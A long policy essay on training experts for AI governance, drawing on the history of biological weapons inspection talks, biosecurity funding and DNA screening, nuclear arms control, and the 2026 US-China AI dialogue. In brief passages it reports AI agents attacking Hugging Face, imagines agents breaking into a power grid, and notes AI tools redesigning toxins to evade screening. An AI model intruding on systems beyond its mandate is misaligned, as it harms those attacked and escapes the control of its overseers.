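Biological weapons inspectors would have no material like plutonium to count. The bacterium that causes anthrax lives in soil in many countries, and a laboratory can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004), an insider's history of the attempt to add inspections to the BWC, notes that a few kilograms of an agent could sicken or kill thousands of people. Equipment that fits in one room could make that much, and a government could take over an ordinary drug factory and grow a batch within days.

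Biology also resembles AI in the other ways that weaken the nuclear model. Universities and companies hold most of the knowledge. Scientists publish much of it, and firms protect the rest as trade secrets, as AI developers do. The techniques change quickly, though more slowly than AI models, and the same fermentation tank can make a vaccine or a weapon. Field-builders can therefore probably learn more from biosecurity than from nuclear arms control, but biosecurity's record is less encouraging. Biosecurity experts have trained hundreds of officials and scientists and changed how companies sell DNA. They also spent six years helping governments negotiate an inspection system that never took effect.

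### Six years of talks

The BWC relied on governments to monitor one another. A government that suspected a breach could consult the other country or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

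Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons in 1969, found it plausible in the 1980s that contaminated meat had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, as the Soviet government claimed. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had carried out biological weapons work. Meselson then took a team to the city, worked out where the victims had been on a single day, and showed that most of them had been downwind of the military site. He could do this because he now had access to the victims' families, which he had lacked in the 1980s.

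By 1991 several governments wanted to negotiate inspections. The United States refused, arguing that no international body could verify the convention, and agreed only to a two-year study by government scientists, known as VEREX. Ward calls the results vague and inconclusive, but the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours such treaties, says the VEREX report concluded that measures were available to strengthen the convention. The biologists had only two years to produce their report, whereas the seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts had twenty years to show governments what their methods could do.

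Negotiations began in 1995 under a mandate calling for measures that were "reliable, cost effective, non-discriminatory and as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Each of these is hard to achieve in biology, and reliable inspections are usually intrusive. By early 1998, the BWC had 140 member countries, including Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, but no formal way of monitoring any of them (Tucker, 1998, *Strengthening the BWC*).

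Delegates discussed annual declarations of important sites, visits to those sites, and investigations of suspected breaches. By May 2001 the draft ran to 343 pages, with many disputed passages in brackets. The chairman, Tibor Toth, had already offered a 218-page compromise. On 25 July the head of the American delegation, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said no changes would make it acceptable. The US government's information service published his full reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (USINFO, 2001). The group's last session ended on 18 August without even an agreed report, according to the Acronym Institute (2001), a British disarmament organisation.

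### What the drug companies wanted to protect

The drug industry accepted more of the proposed system than its critics sometimes suggest. In August 2000, scientists from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), an independent group, and staff from drug companies and their trade association jointly wrote *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier et al., 2000). It reports that both sides supported annual declarations and investigations of suspected cheating but disagreed about routine visits to sites that nobody suspected. The FAS scientists considered such visits essential, while the companies thought the visits were not worth the risk to their secrets and reputations.

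Those secrets were valuable and easy to reveal by accident. A single strain of bacteria can represent a large part of a company's investment. Mahley added that a plant's total capacity reveals the size of its market and that the arrangement of its equipment can show how the firm produces more cheaply than its rivals. Covering up the equipment might make visitors suspicious, and a competitor could exploit that suspicion.

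Companies could also cite a February 1994 visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in Indiana, made under an agreement between the United States, Britain and Russia. The State Department handled the visit poorly, and the industry became warier of foreign inspectors.

The joint article proposed managed access, which the American chemical industry had helped devise for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Visitors and hosts negotiate over what the visitors may see. The hosts can protect confidential things but must make every reasonable effort to answer the visitors' questions in another way. Both groups wanted the site's manager, not a government official, to make these decisions, and wanted companies to be able to comment on proposed inspectors.

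Managed access depends on trained people on both sides. The inspector has to recognise when a substitute for full access answers the question, and the site manager has to know enough about weapons programmes to see why the inspector is asking. Embedded evaluators and AI companies need similar expertise when they argue over redactions. A 1999 bill in Congress proposed trial visits during the negotiations, which would have given both sides practice. Critics of the American decision later complained about the lack of such trials.

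### Why the talks failed

Mahley gave mainly technical reasons. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognisable plants, which inspectors can list and visit regularly. By contrast, he said, the United States alone had thousands of relevant biological sites, possibly tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Visiting them all would have required an organisation so large, and staff with such rare skills, that no delegation was willing to contemplate it. Part of his objection was therefore a shortage of experts, but without a treaty governments had no reason to train them. The BWC's support office in Geneva has had three or four staff for most of its existence, while the organisation that polices the chemical treaty has about 500.

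Many people blamed lobbying by drug companies, which Mahley denied (USINFO). The Pentagon and the CIA also had secret biodefence projects that inspections might have exposed. The new Bush administration disliked several other international agreements too, and in 2001 it turned against the Kyoto climate treaty and announced that it would leave the ABM Treaty.

Ward, who was deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, thinks the talks would have failed anyway. In his account, Russia proposed definitions and permitted quantities of germs that would have shielded its suspected weapons work, Iran, China and others wanted to dismantle Western export controls, and many developing countries treated the convention as a promise of economic aid. In May 2001 China, Iran, Pakistan and others asked to go back to the old draft, so agreement was not close. The United States could not lead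 either, because its agencies disagreed about what kind of system they wanted. Ward had an interest in defending his delegation's record, but his evidence about the other countries' demands comes largely from negotiating papers that anyone can check.

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the American decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments. Supporters of the draft argued that it was meant to make cheating riskier and did not need to find every laboratory. By Ward's account, the Clinton administration had held a similar view. The two sides disagreed partly about how much proof is enough, a question biologists can't settle for a government.

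The lesson of this episode for AI depends on which explanation is right. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements, mentions only the American worry about proprietary information in its summary of lessons. If that was the main obstacle, more inspectors with practice in managed access might have helped. If biology is too widely spread to inspect, the money would do more good spent on vaccines and disease detection. And if Russia was protecting a weapons programme, no amount of expertise in Geneva would have produced a good treaty. The evidence supports all three to some degree, but Ward's account of the other delegations makes it doubtful that better training alone would have changed the result.

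### Foundation money before and after the anthrax letters

In 2000, a year before letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began funding biosecurity, and it spent $44.1 million over ten years. It supported a centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) that later became the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and an Interpol programme that trained police around the world. It also paid for the Fink report, in which a National Academies committee described the kinds of experiments that scientists should consider carefully before doing.

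Sloan says US government funding for biodefence rose by more than 2,000% between 2000 and 2010, and gives its own programme some of the credit. The anthrax letters are a far more likely cause. Much of the public money went on things other than policy experts. In 2004, for example, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs.

Foundations lost interest sooner than the government did. Paula Olsiewski, who directed Sloan's programme, described the field to GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, in *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013). The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation had left, and she thought political pressure faded whenever several years passed without a major attack. Sloan usually funds a subject for ten years, so it had always been likely to leave. GiveWell knew of only one foundation with a dedicated biosecurity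 programme, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which spent about $1.5 million on the subject in 2011, while Sloan had averaged $4.4 million a year. Somebody who entered the field at the height of the alarm in 2002 would have found very few private funders ten years later.

Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, then became the main private supporter. In October 2016 it gave the Johns Hopkins centre $2,744,000 to run its Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship for three years. Three months later it added $16 million over three years, its largest biosecurity grant to that date (Open Philanthropy, *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security*, 2017). In 2019 it gave another $20,192,755, partly for the fellowship (Open Philanthropy). It gave $1,860,000 for graduate students in 2020 (Open Philanthropy) and later $3,908,161 for the doctoral programme (Open Philanthropy).

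These five grants add up to about $44.7 million, slightly more than Sloan spent on its whole programme, not adjusted for inflation. Stable funding let the centre plan years ahead. But a field whose main funder changes its mind and leaves is in the same position as the university centres that depended on McGeorge Bundy at Ford.

### The Emerging Leaders fellowship

The fellowship began in 2012 with support from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, according to the UPMC Center for Health Security, now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Fellows keep their jobs, don't have to move, and meet for a few multi-day events. The centre pays for their travel, meals and lodging. It reports applicant numbers in its yearly announcements, such as *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2022) and the later ones for the classes of 2024,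 2025 and 2026.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 228 | 30 | 13% |
| 2024 | about 350 | 30 | 9% |
| 2025 | more than 300 | 31 | about 10% |
| 2026 | more than 270 | 25 | about 9% |

The 2016 class had 28 fellows. If the next three classes were the same size, Open Philanthropy's first grant came to about $33,000 per fellow. Its 2020 grant paid for four doctoral students for four years each, four master's students for one year each, and some staff time, which comes to $93,000 per year of study. A part-time fellowship is therefore a cheap way to reach people who already have a profession, and the centre could probably fill more places, judging by the number of applicants.

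The published figures don't show how much difference the fellowship made. The centre counts more than 330 alumni and lists their employers by class (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security), but the lists seem to show where people worked when they joined. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, for example, appears under the University of Oxford in the class of 2018. By September 2019 he was Open Philanthropy's investigator for the grant that renewed the fellowship's funding. He knew the programme first-hand, but a funder that wants an independent judgement should not ask a former fellow.

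The lists show that ten of the 25 fellows in the 2026 class worked for governments, the European Commission or the World Health Organization when they joined, and only one worked for a company, which was a defence contractor. The programme already supplies people to AI governance. The class of 2025 included someone from the UK AISI, and the class of 2026 included someone from the Centre for the Governance of AI. SecureBio, which now reviews part of Anthropic's risk reports, has had a fellow in each of the last three classes.

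Chris Bakerlee, a member of the 2021 class, has estimated that only about 160 people work full-time on biological threats to humanity's survival. The fellowship has twice as many alumni, but most of them probably work on broader biosecurity problems, such as hospital preparedness or ordinary outbreaks, and some may have left the field. An alumni count therefore isn't a reliable measure of a field's size.

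### Skill that slows misuse

Written instructions are rarely enough to make a biological weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, and in the early 1990s it tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax. Neither agent is known to have killed anyone, partly because the cult's anthrax was a harmless strain used in veterinary vaccines. The cult then turned to sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Governments have also struggled. When the Soviet Union began making an anthrax weapon at a new plant in Kazakhstan in the 1980s, it had written procedures but still needed to bring in experienced staff from an older site.

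Much of what these people lacked was tacit knowledge. Ward's warning about a single room of equipment applies mainly to governments that already have people with that knowledge. For everyone else, the difficulty of laboratory work has given defenders time, which may be one reason a small field with irregular funding has not yet suffered a catastrophe. AI gives defenders less time because a trained model already contains much of the skill, and anyone who copies the model gets that skill.

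Because weapons work depended on tacit skill, governments could also try to limit its spread through the people who had it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union and Japan helped set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would not sell their skills abroad. A similar scheme for AI researchers might keep some new methods from spreading, but it would do nothing about models that developers have already released.

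AI may weaken this protection in biology as well. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, people who used its Claude Opus 4 model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as those of people who had only the internet. The trial tested written plans, and a better plan does not give anyone laboratory skill. Judging how much the plan matters takes someone who has grown viruses and seen most attempts fail. A programme that trains people to assess AI's biological risks should therefore recruit experienced laboratory workers or give its policy fellows some months of laboratory work.

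### DNA companies and their screeners

Biology has one partial chokepoint, the companies that make DNA to order. Many researchers now buy DNA from them instead of cutting genes out of living things. Companies that screen orders use software to compare each one with the genes of dangerous organisms. If the software finds a match, an employee with biological training reviews the order, asks the customer what it is for, and decides whether to fill it. Several large suppliers agreed on a common procedure in 2009, and US guidance has asked firms to screen since 2010. Olsiewski says Sloan's work was part of the reason for the guidance.

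The people who screen DNA orders protect the public, but they work for the companies that sell the DNA. Those companies lose money on every order they refuse, and the cost of a biologist's time stays roughly the same while the price of DNA falls. US guidance does not require screening. In 2024 the government tied federal research money to buying from firms that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that rule. In a test reported in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

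The screeners' knowledge also goes out of date. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that they would probably still work but screening software would often miss them. The researchers worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, but the improved programs still missed some of the redesigned toxins.

AI companies now employ people in similar jobs, who review suspicious use and decide which customers may use restricted capabilities. Most training in AI governance prepares people for government, research institutes or technical research, so these reviewers learn mostly from their own employers. The biosecurity fellowship has included only a few people in equivalent jobs, including one fellow from Twist Bioscience, which sells DNA, and one from Aclid, which makes screening software.

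A foundation could pay for a short course for reviewers from several AI companies, taught partly by DNA screeners. Students could practise on invented customers, so the companies would not have to reveal how their models work. Governments could also give the reviewer's job legal standing. British banks must name someone to report suspected money laundering, and that person has legal duties beyond the employer's instructions. An AI company's chief reviewer could owe a similar duty to a government AI institute.

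Outsiders could quickly test whether the training worked by sending disguised requests, as the MIT researchers did, and comparing trained and untrained reviewers. Screening still covers less in AI than in biology, because a customer who wants a long piece of DNA usually has to return to a supplier, whereas someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it without making further requests.

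### Asilomar

People who want scientists to govern themselves often point to the 1975 Asilomar conference in California. Two years earlier, biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone some of these experiments until they understood the risks, and researchers appear to have complied. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar the following February. They replaced the pause with rules that required stronger safety measures for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned many of these rules into guidelines for the research it funded.

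Several conditions made this possible. Few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders mostly knew one another. The scientists and their staff were in the most immediate danger. The pause was meant to be short. NIH paid for much of the research, so it could enforce the rules by threatening to withdraw grants. There was hardly any industry yet, and Genentech, the first well-known company to use the technique, began only in 1976. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly expanding a weapons programme that would use the same methods.

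Enforcement weakened where these conditions did not hold. In 2013 Olsiewski noted that the NIH guidelines covered federally funded research and that few explicit rules restricted private companies. To show the limits of expert advice, she cited experiments that made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between ferrets. The government's biosecurity advisers at first opposed publishing the work, but it came out anyway.

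Frontier AI lacks nearly all of these conditions. Companies fund their own research, have products to sell, and do not employ most of the people who might be harmed. In January 2017 AI researchers met at the same conference centre and endorsed 23 principles, including one that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but no funder could withhold money from a company that ignored the principles.

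For a field-builder, the most useful part of Asilomar was the rules that followed. NIH told institutions to set up committees to review recombinant DNA experiments, and over time universities hired biosafety officers who knew the rules and visited the laboratories. The rules created permanent jobs that people had to learn to do, whereas the conference had trained nobody. Governments that fund AI research could start a similar system by requiring a trained reviewer at every university that takes their money. Companies would be exempt unless legislators extended the requirement to them.

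### Biosecurity looks to AI safety

In 2026, *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* reversed the comparison, using AI as an example for biosecurity. Abbey, writing for a team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), credits training programmes with much of the progress in AI safety and governance, and says biosecurity is now probably the more neglected field. Her team wants organisations that run AI programmes to add talks, workshops and research mentoring on biology. It is most interested in defences that would work against any germ: protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and other barriers, early detection, and rapidly developed drugs and vaccines.

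Several people who run biosecurity programmes replied, and most agreed. One organiser, who disclosed a conflict of interest, reported nearly 40 applications to teach local versions of an introductory course, with three weeks still to go. Some people in the field say more bluntly that biosecurity did a bad job of building its community in the past. They attribute AI safety's success more to several years of hard work by its organisers than to the attention ChatGPT brought.

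Everyone giving this account has something to gain from it. Coefficient Giving paid for many of the AI programmes it praises, and the post invites readers to apply to its fund. The organisers want grants. Their claim may still be right, but most of the evidence that AI safety's programmes worked comes from the programmes' own alumni surveys. Coefficient Giving had also spent heavily on biosecurity for years before deciding that the field was neglected, so its earlier choices are partly to blame for the neglect.

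The AI programmes also grew while companies, institutes and non-profits were hiring their graduates. A biologist who finishes a mentoring scheme on protective masks needs a manufacturer, health agency or university to hire her. One commenter, who hopes to run disease-detection pilots in poorer countries, wrote that researchers there often have the interest and talent but lack places to do the work. A funded laboratory would help them more than another course. Coefficient Giving could test whether the AI model suits biology by counting, two years after the first new programmes end, how many of their graduates have paid work on the four defences it wants to build.

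## Whether experts influence policy without an agreed danger

Every model for building expertise assumes that governments act on experts' advice. When a programme's graduates find paid work, that shows demand for them but not that governments follow their advice. In nuclear history, some experts seem to have changed policy while governments ignored others, and one of the worst failures came when everyone already knew how terrible the weapon was.

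### Missile defence and fallout

The Pugwash conferences grew out of a manifesto that Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others issued in 1955. Twenty-two scientists attended the first meeting in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. The Americans spoke only for themselves. The Soviet participants needed their government's permission to travel and reported to it afterwards, so the arguments they heard could reach Moscow.

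Missile defence is the best evidence that meetings between American and Soviet scientists mattered. In June 1967 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Kosygin replied, in effect, that there was nothing wrong with defending one's people. Five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty. By then Soviet scientists had been hearing the American argument for eight years, at Pugwash and in Paul Doty's study group. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, argues that these contacts helped to change Soviet policy. He adds that the Soviet system gave scientists few ways to reach a leader, but that a leader they persuaded could act with little opposition.

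Both governments already feared nuclear war, though. The scientists convinced them of something less obvious, that missile defenses could make it more likely. AI governance experts often first have to persuade officials that there is a serious danger at all.

Radioactive fallout is a closer parallel because governments disputed the danger. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with more than twice the force its designers had predicted, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The US Atomic Energy Commission still maintained that fallout from testing was a minor hazard. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists. Volunteers in St. Louis collected baby teeth, which showed rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions. In 1963 the United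 States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

State interests shaped that treaty too. The three powers could still test underground, and President Kennedy hoped a ban would hinder China. But the scientists had made a disputed danger measurable, and governments gave up the tests that people had learned to fear. The scientists' influence depended on a harm that was already happening. Specialists who worry mainly about future AI systems have no equivalent of the baby teeth that scientists collected to measure fallout, although the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave them a concrete case to examine.

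### An agency of their own

In 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) within the US government. By law its director advised the president and the secretary of state, so an official responsible for limiting weapons could argue with the departments that wanted more of them. The agency kept lawyers, physicists and diplomats on its payroll between negotiations and paid for outside research.

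The best early result of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) was probably the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. In the mid-1960s, parts of the State Department favoured a NATO fleet that would have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons. ACDA's leaders preferred a treaty, which Moscow would not sign until that plan was dropped. George Bunn, the agency's general counsel, helped negotiate the text. President Johnson's loss of interest in the fleet mattered at least as much as the agency's work, but when he changed course, the agency had people ready to draft the treaty.

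ACDA was weak whenever the president wanted to work without it. Its director, Gerard Smith, led the American delegation that negotiated the ABM Treaty, while Henry Kissinger bargained separately with the Soviet ambassador. Smith learned of the breakthrough of May 1971 only shortly before the public did. After the treaty, Senator Henry Jackson and others complained that the negotiators had conceded too much. In 1973 Smith left, the agency lost about a third of its budget, and most of its senior officials were soon gone. President Clinton agreed in 1997 to fold the agency into the State Department, when he needed its chief opponent in the Senate to allow a vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it closed in 1999.

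Washington has nothing similar for AI. CAISI employs people who test models, but its director has no legal right to tell the president that the Commerce Department is wrong.

### Agreement about the danger was not enough

In January 1946, five months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly set up a commission on atomic energy in its first resolution. Robert Oppenheimer and four other consultants wrote much of the American plan. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run its dangerous atomic plants. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, added punishments that no country could veto. Under the plan, the United States would have given up its bombs only at the last stage.

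The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons before anyone discussed inspection, the reverse of the order in the Baruch Plan. At the end of December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further.

The plan would probably have failed even without Baruch's additions, which critics have blamed. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb two weeks after Hiroshima, and his scientists tested one in 1949. Everyone understood what the weapon did to a city, and for Stalin that was a reason to want it. The governments disagreed about who would be safer while the plan took effect, and physicists could not settle that question.

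New START failed even though far more expertise was available. The treaty came into force in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The two countries inspected each other's bases more than 300 times before the pandemic stopped inspections in 2020. Russia refused to let them resume in August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. The two governments had already used the single extension of up to five years that the treaty allowed, so it expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year, but President Trump preferred to have American nuclear experts work on a better treaty.

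That earlier extension shows what the same experts could do under a willing president. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, with 16 days left on the treaty, and two weeks later the two governments agreed to extend it. They could move quickly because the limits, the inspection rules and the people who understood them were already in place. Five years later those experts still had their knowledge, but the war and Trump's view of the treaty left them with little to do.

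### How much credit the experts deserve

Historians who credit experts with influencing policy, as Adler does in his account of how arms control theory reached Moscow, have to show that governments would otherwise have acted differently. The negotiations of 1969–72 allow a rough check, because arms controllers wanted to limit missile defences and many of them also wanted to ban missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Smith pressed for a halt to testing these missiles. The White House eventually offered a ban that depended on inspections in the Soviet Union, which Moscow was almost certain to refuse.

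The same experts, with the same access and much the same theory, got a limit on missile defence but not on multiple warheads. The United States was ahead in multiple warheads and did not want to give up its lead. Missile defence already faced opposition at home. Suburban residents near Chicago and other cities had protested against nuclear-armed interceptors nearby, with help from local physicists, and in August 1969 the programme survived a tied Senate vote. The historian James Cameron argues in his book *The Double Game* that Nixon never accepted the theory behind the missile defence treaty and signed it because Congress would not pay for a larger defence.

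Even the treaty only partly followed the theory, because it let each side defend its capital. The Soviet Union had already begun building defences around Moscow.

Here, state interest decided whether there would be a limit, and experts strongly influenced its form. The physicists had also made it harder to win support for missile defence in Congress, so state interest wasn't wholly independent of them. They had much less success opposing a weapon in which their own government was ahead.

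For AI, this suggests that American experts will have more success with rules that require little sacrifice from the United States than with limits on what its leading companies can build.

### Dispute and demand in 2026

AI specialists disagree about the danger. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put it at 10% or more. The survey predates most of the systems that now worry people, but no later event has produced a shared understanding like the one that followed Hiroshima.

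In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter warning of risks up to and including human extinction. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns with outsiders. The letter had authority because the signatories knew the work, but some signed anonymously. Most of the evidence behind their concern was also confidential, whereas Pauling's petitioners could point to published measurements.

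Governments are asking for experts without first agreeing on whether AI threatens human extinction. The White House accord of September 2026 commits the companies that signed it to independent evaluation, and the evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have since let in need staff. The presidents of the United States and China do not agree on whether the world needs common rules. On 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). According to a Fox News report relayed in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Trump also said that he and Xi both want regulations, though he may have meant national ones.

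### The US-China talks

The Biden administration held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to try again. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials backed the idea partly because talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. A government can want that insight without accepting any particular view of the danger.

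The two sides then held a first dialogue on AI in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

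That round was separate from the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, says the two governments had confirmed the 27th. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the September round. UDN says their teams had since discussed the agenda and who should attend, but names no technical expert on either side.

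Arms control veterans would expect diplomats and defence officials to lead AI talks, as they did in the Geneva round. The new talks run through trade negotiations, where AI competes for attention with tariffs and farm exports. A fellow placed in the Treasury Department may therefore be closer to the talks than one in an arms control office.

Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This is work for the staff of government AI institutes. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Trump is more willing to talk because he believes the United States is ahead, but calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

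The incident channel may need experts sooner. Stephen Wu, an investor, asks in that article whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, calls for the two sides to agree on which events they must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. Its writer had spoken to participants in unofficial US-China meetings, so outside experts have at least some influence on the Chinese discussion.

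Nuclear arms control offers a good precedent for staffing such a channel. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which exchanged notices of missile launches and treaty data around the clock. The centers gave trained people steady jobs that did not depend on the next summit. An AI version would be harder to staff. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's power grid, somebody would have to establish from the agents' records, within hours, that nobody had ordered an attack. Investigators from METR and Redwood needed six days at OpenAI, with the company's help, to study one week of such records.

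After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) has Xi saying only that AI should always remain under human control. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Washington was therefore willing to make a promise that gave up little while it protected its advantage, as it had done over multiple warheads.

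### Scientists without governments behind them

Scientists from China and the West were meeting before their governments resumed talks. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023 and moved to Beijing, Venice and Shanghai over the next two years. Participants have included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, among other limits. In Venice that September, they called on governments to prepare jointly for emergencies, including by reporting incidents.

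Two years later the presidents agreed on an incident channel. The scientists who signed the Venice statement may deserve some credit, since officials who need an idea quickly tend to pick one that respected people have already discussed. But the presidents might have agreed without them, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before the announcement and governments have known about hotlines since 1963. To show that the scientists influenced the agreement, a historian would need to find officials who had read the statement or taken advice from a signatory.

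Most of these scientists are professors, and some of the Chinese ones also advise their government. Western participants cannot always tell whether a Chinese colleague is giving a personal opinion or an approved one. At Pugwash that uncertainty was useful, because a Soviet academician's remark might be a hint from Moscow. The professors on both sides today are also limited because they do not run the companies whose models they discuss.

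Company scientists know more than professors but may share less, because their employers guard trade secrets and the Americans among them must also consider export rules when they talk to Chinese colleagues. Neither group can make promises on behalf of a government. But a company can adopt a rule without waiting for a treaty, which Soviet physicists could not do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks for their most advanced models. Companies can easily sign and revise such promises, so scientists on both sides would need some way to learn whether the other side's companies kept them.

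Unofficial contact can also do harm. In late 1962 the main obstacle to a ban on all nuclear tests was how many inspections each side would accept on its territory. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, and Arthur Dean, his negotiator, each discussed possible numbers with a Soviet counterpart. Nikita Khrushchev came to believe that about three a year would satisfy Washington. He persuaded his colleagues to offer that many, then learned that the Americans wanted at least seven and felt tricked. Wiesner and Dean were both officials, so scientists with no official role are at even greater risk of sounding as though they speak for their government.

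A programme that sends AI researchers to meet Chinese colleagues should teach them to make clear whose views they are expressing and to report what they hear to their own government. Few technical courses include this, and teaching it would take a day or two.

### Training ahead of demand

At their 2026 workshop, AI verification researchers disagreed over whether working tools would change leaders' minds. In 1963, Washington and Moscow were four inspections a year apart. Better seismology might have closed the gap by leaving fewer unexplained tremors to inspect, although the Senate might still have rejected the treaty. Better instruments would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Ready-made tools are most useful when leaders are already close to a deal, and nobody can predict when that will be, so somebody has to build the tools and train people beforehand.

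The timetable of the US-China talks supports this. The first dialogue took place in September, four months after the agreement in May, and the next was set for about two months later. According to 玉渊谭天, people involved on the Chinese side said the September dialogue had left too little time for concrete issues. Someone who started a three-month fellowship on the day of the May announcement would have finished shortly before the first round and would have had no standing with either side.

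Some people trained early will leave the field before they are needed. The table shows how many people a field-builder would have to train now to have 20 available later, if the same share left every year.

| Share leaving each year | Trained now for 20 in five years | Trained now for 20 in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | about 30 | about 46 |
| 15% | about 45 | about 102 |
| 25% | about 84 | about 355 |

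The first row is close to the US nuclear weapons complex, where median tenure is about eight years. Nobody has published a reliable departure rate for AI governance, but the pay at frontier developers could easily push it higher. Some people who leave come back, as Paul Robinson did, so a reserve of former specialists has some value if someone keeps their contact details and invites them to an exercise every year.

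Lowering attrition from 25% to 15% would do more for the ten-year total than tripling the number of trainees. The surest way to lower it is to give people work that is needed whether or not the talks succeed. ACDA's lawyers had existing treaties to look after, and NORSAR's seismologists assessed earthquake risk for a power station. An AI specialist could test models at a government institute for most of the year and spend two weeks practising incident reports with Chinese counterparts. If the dialogue stopped after a round or two, that person would still have a job and be available when it resumed.
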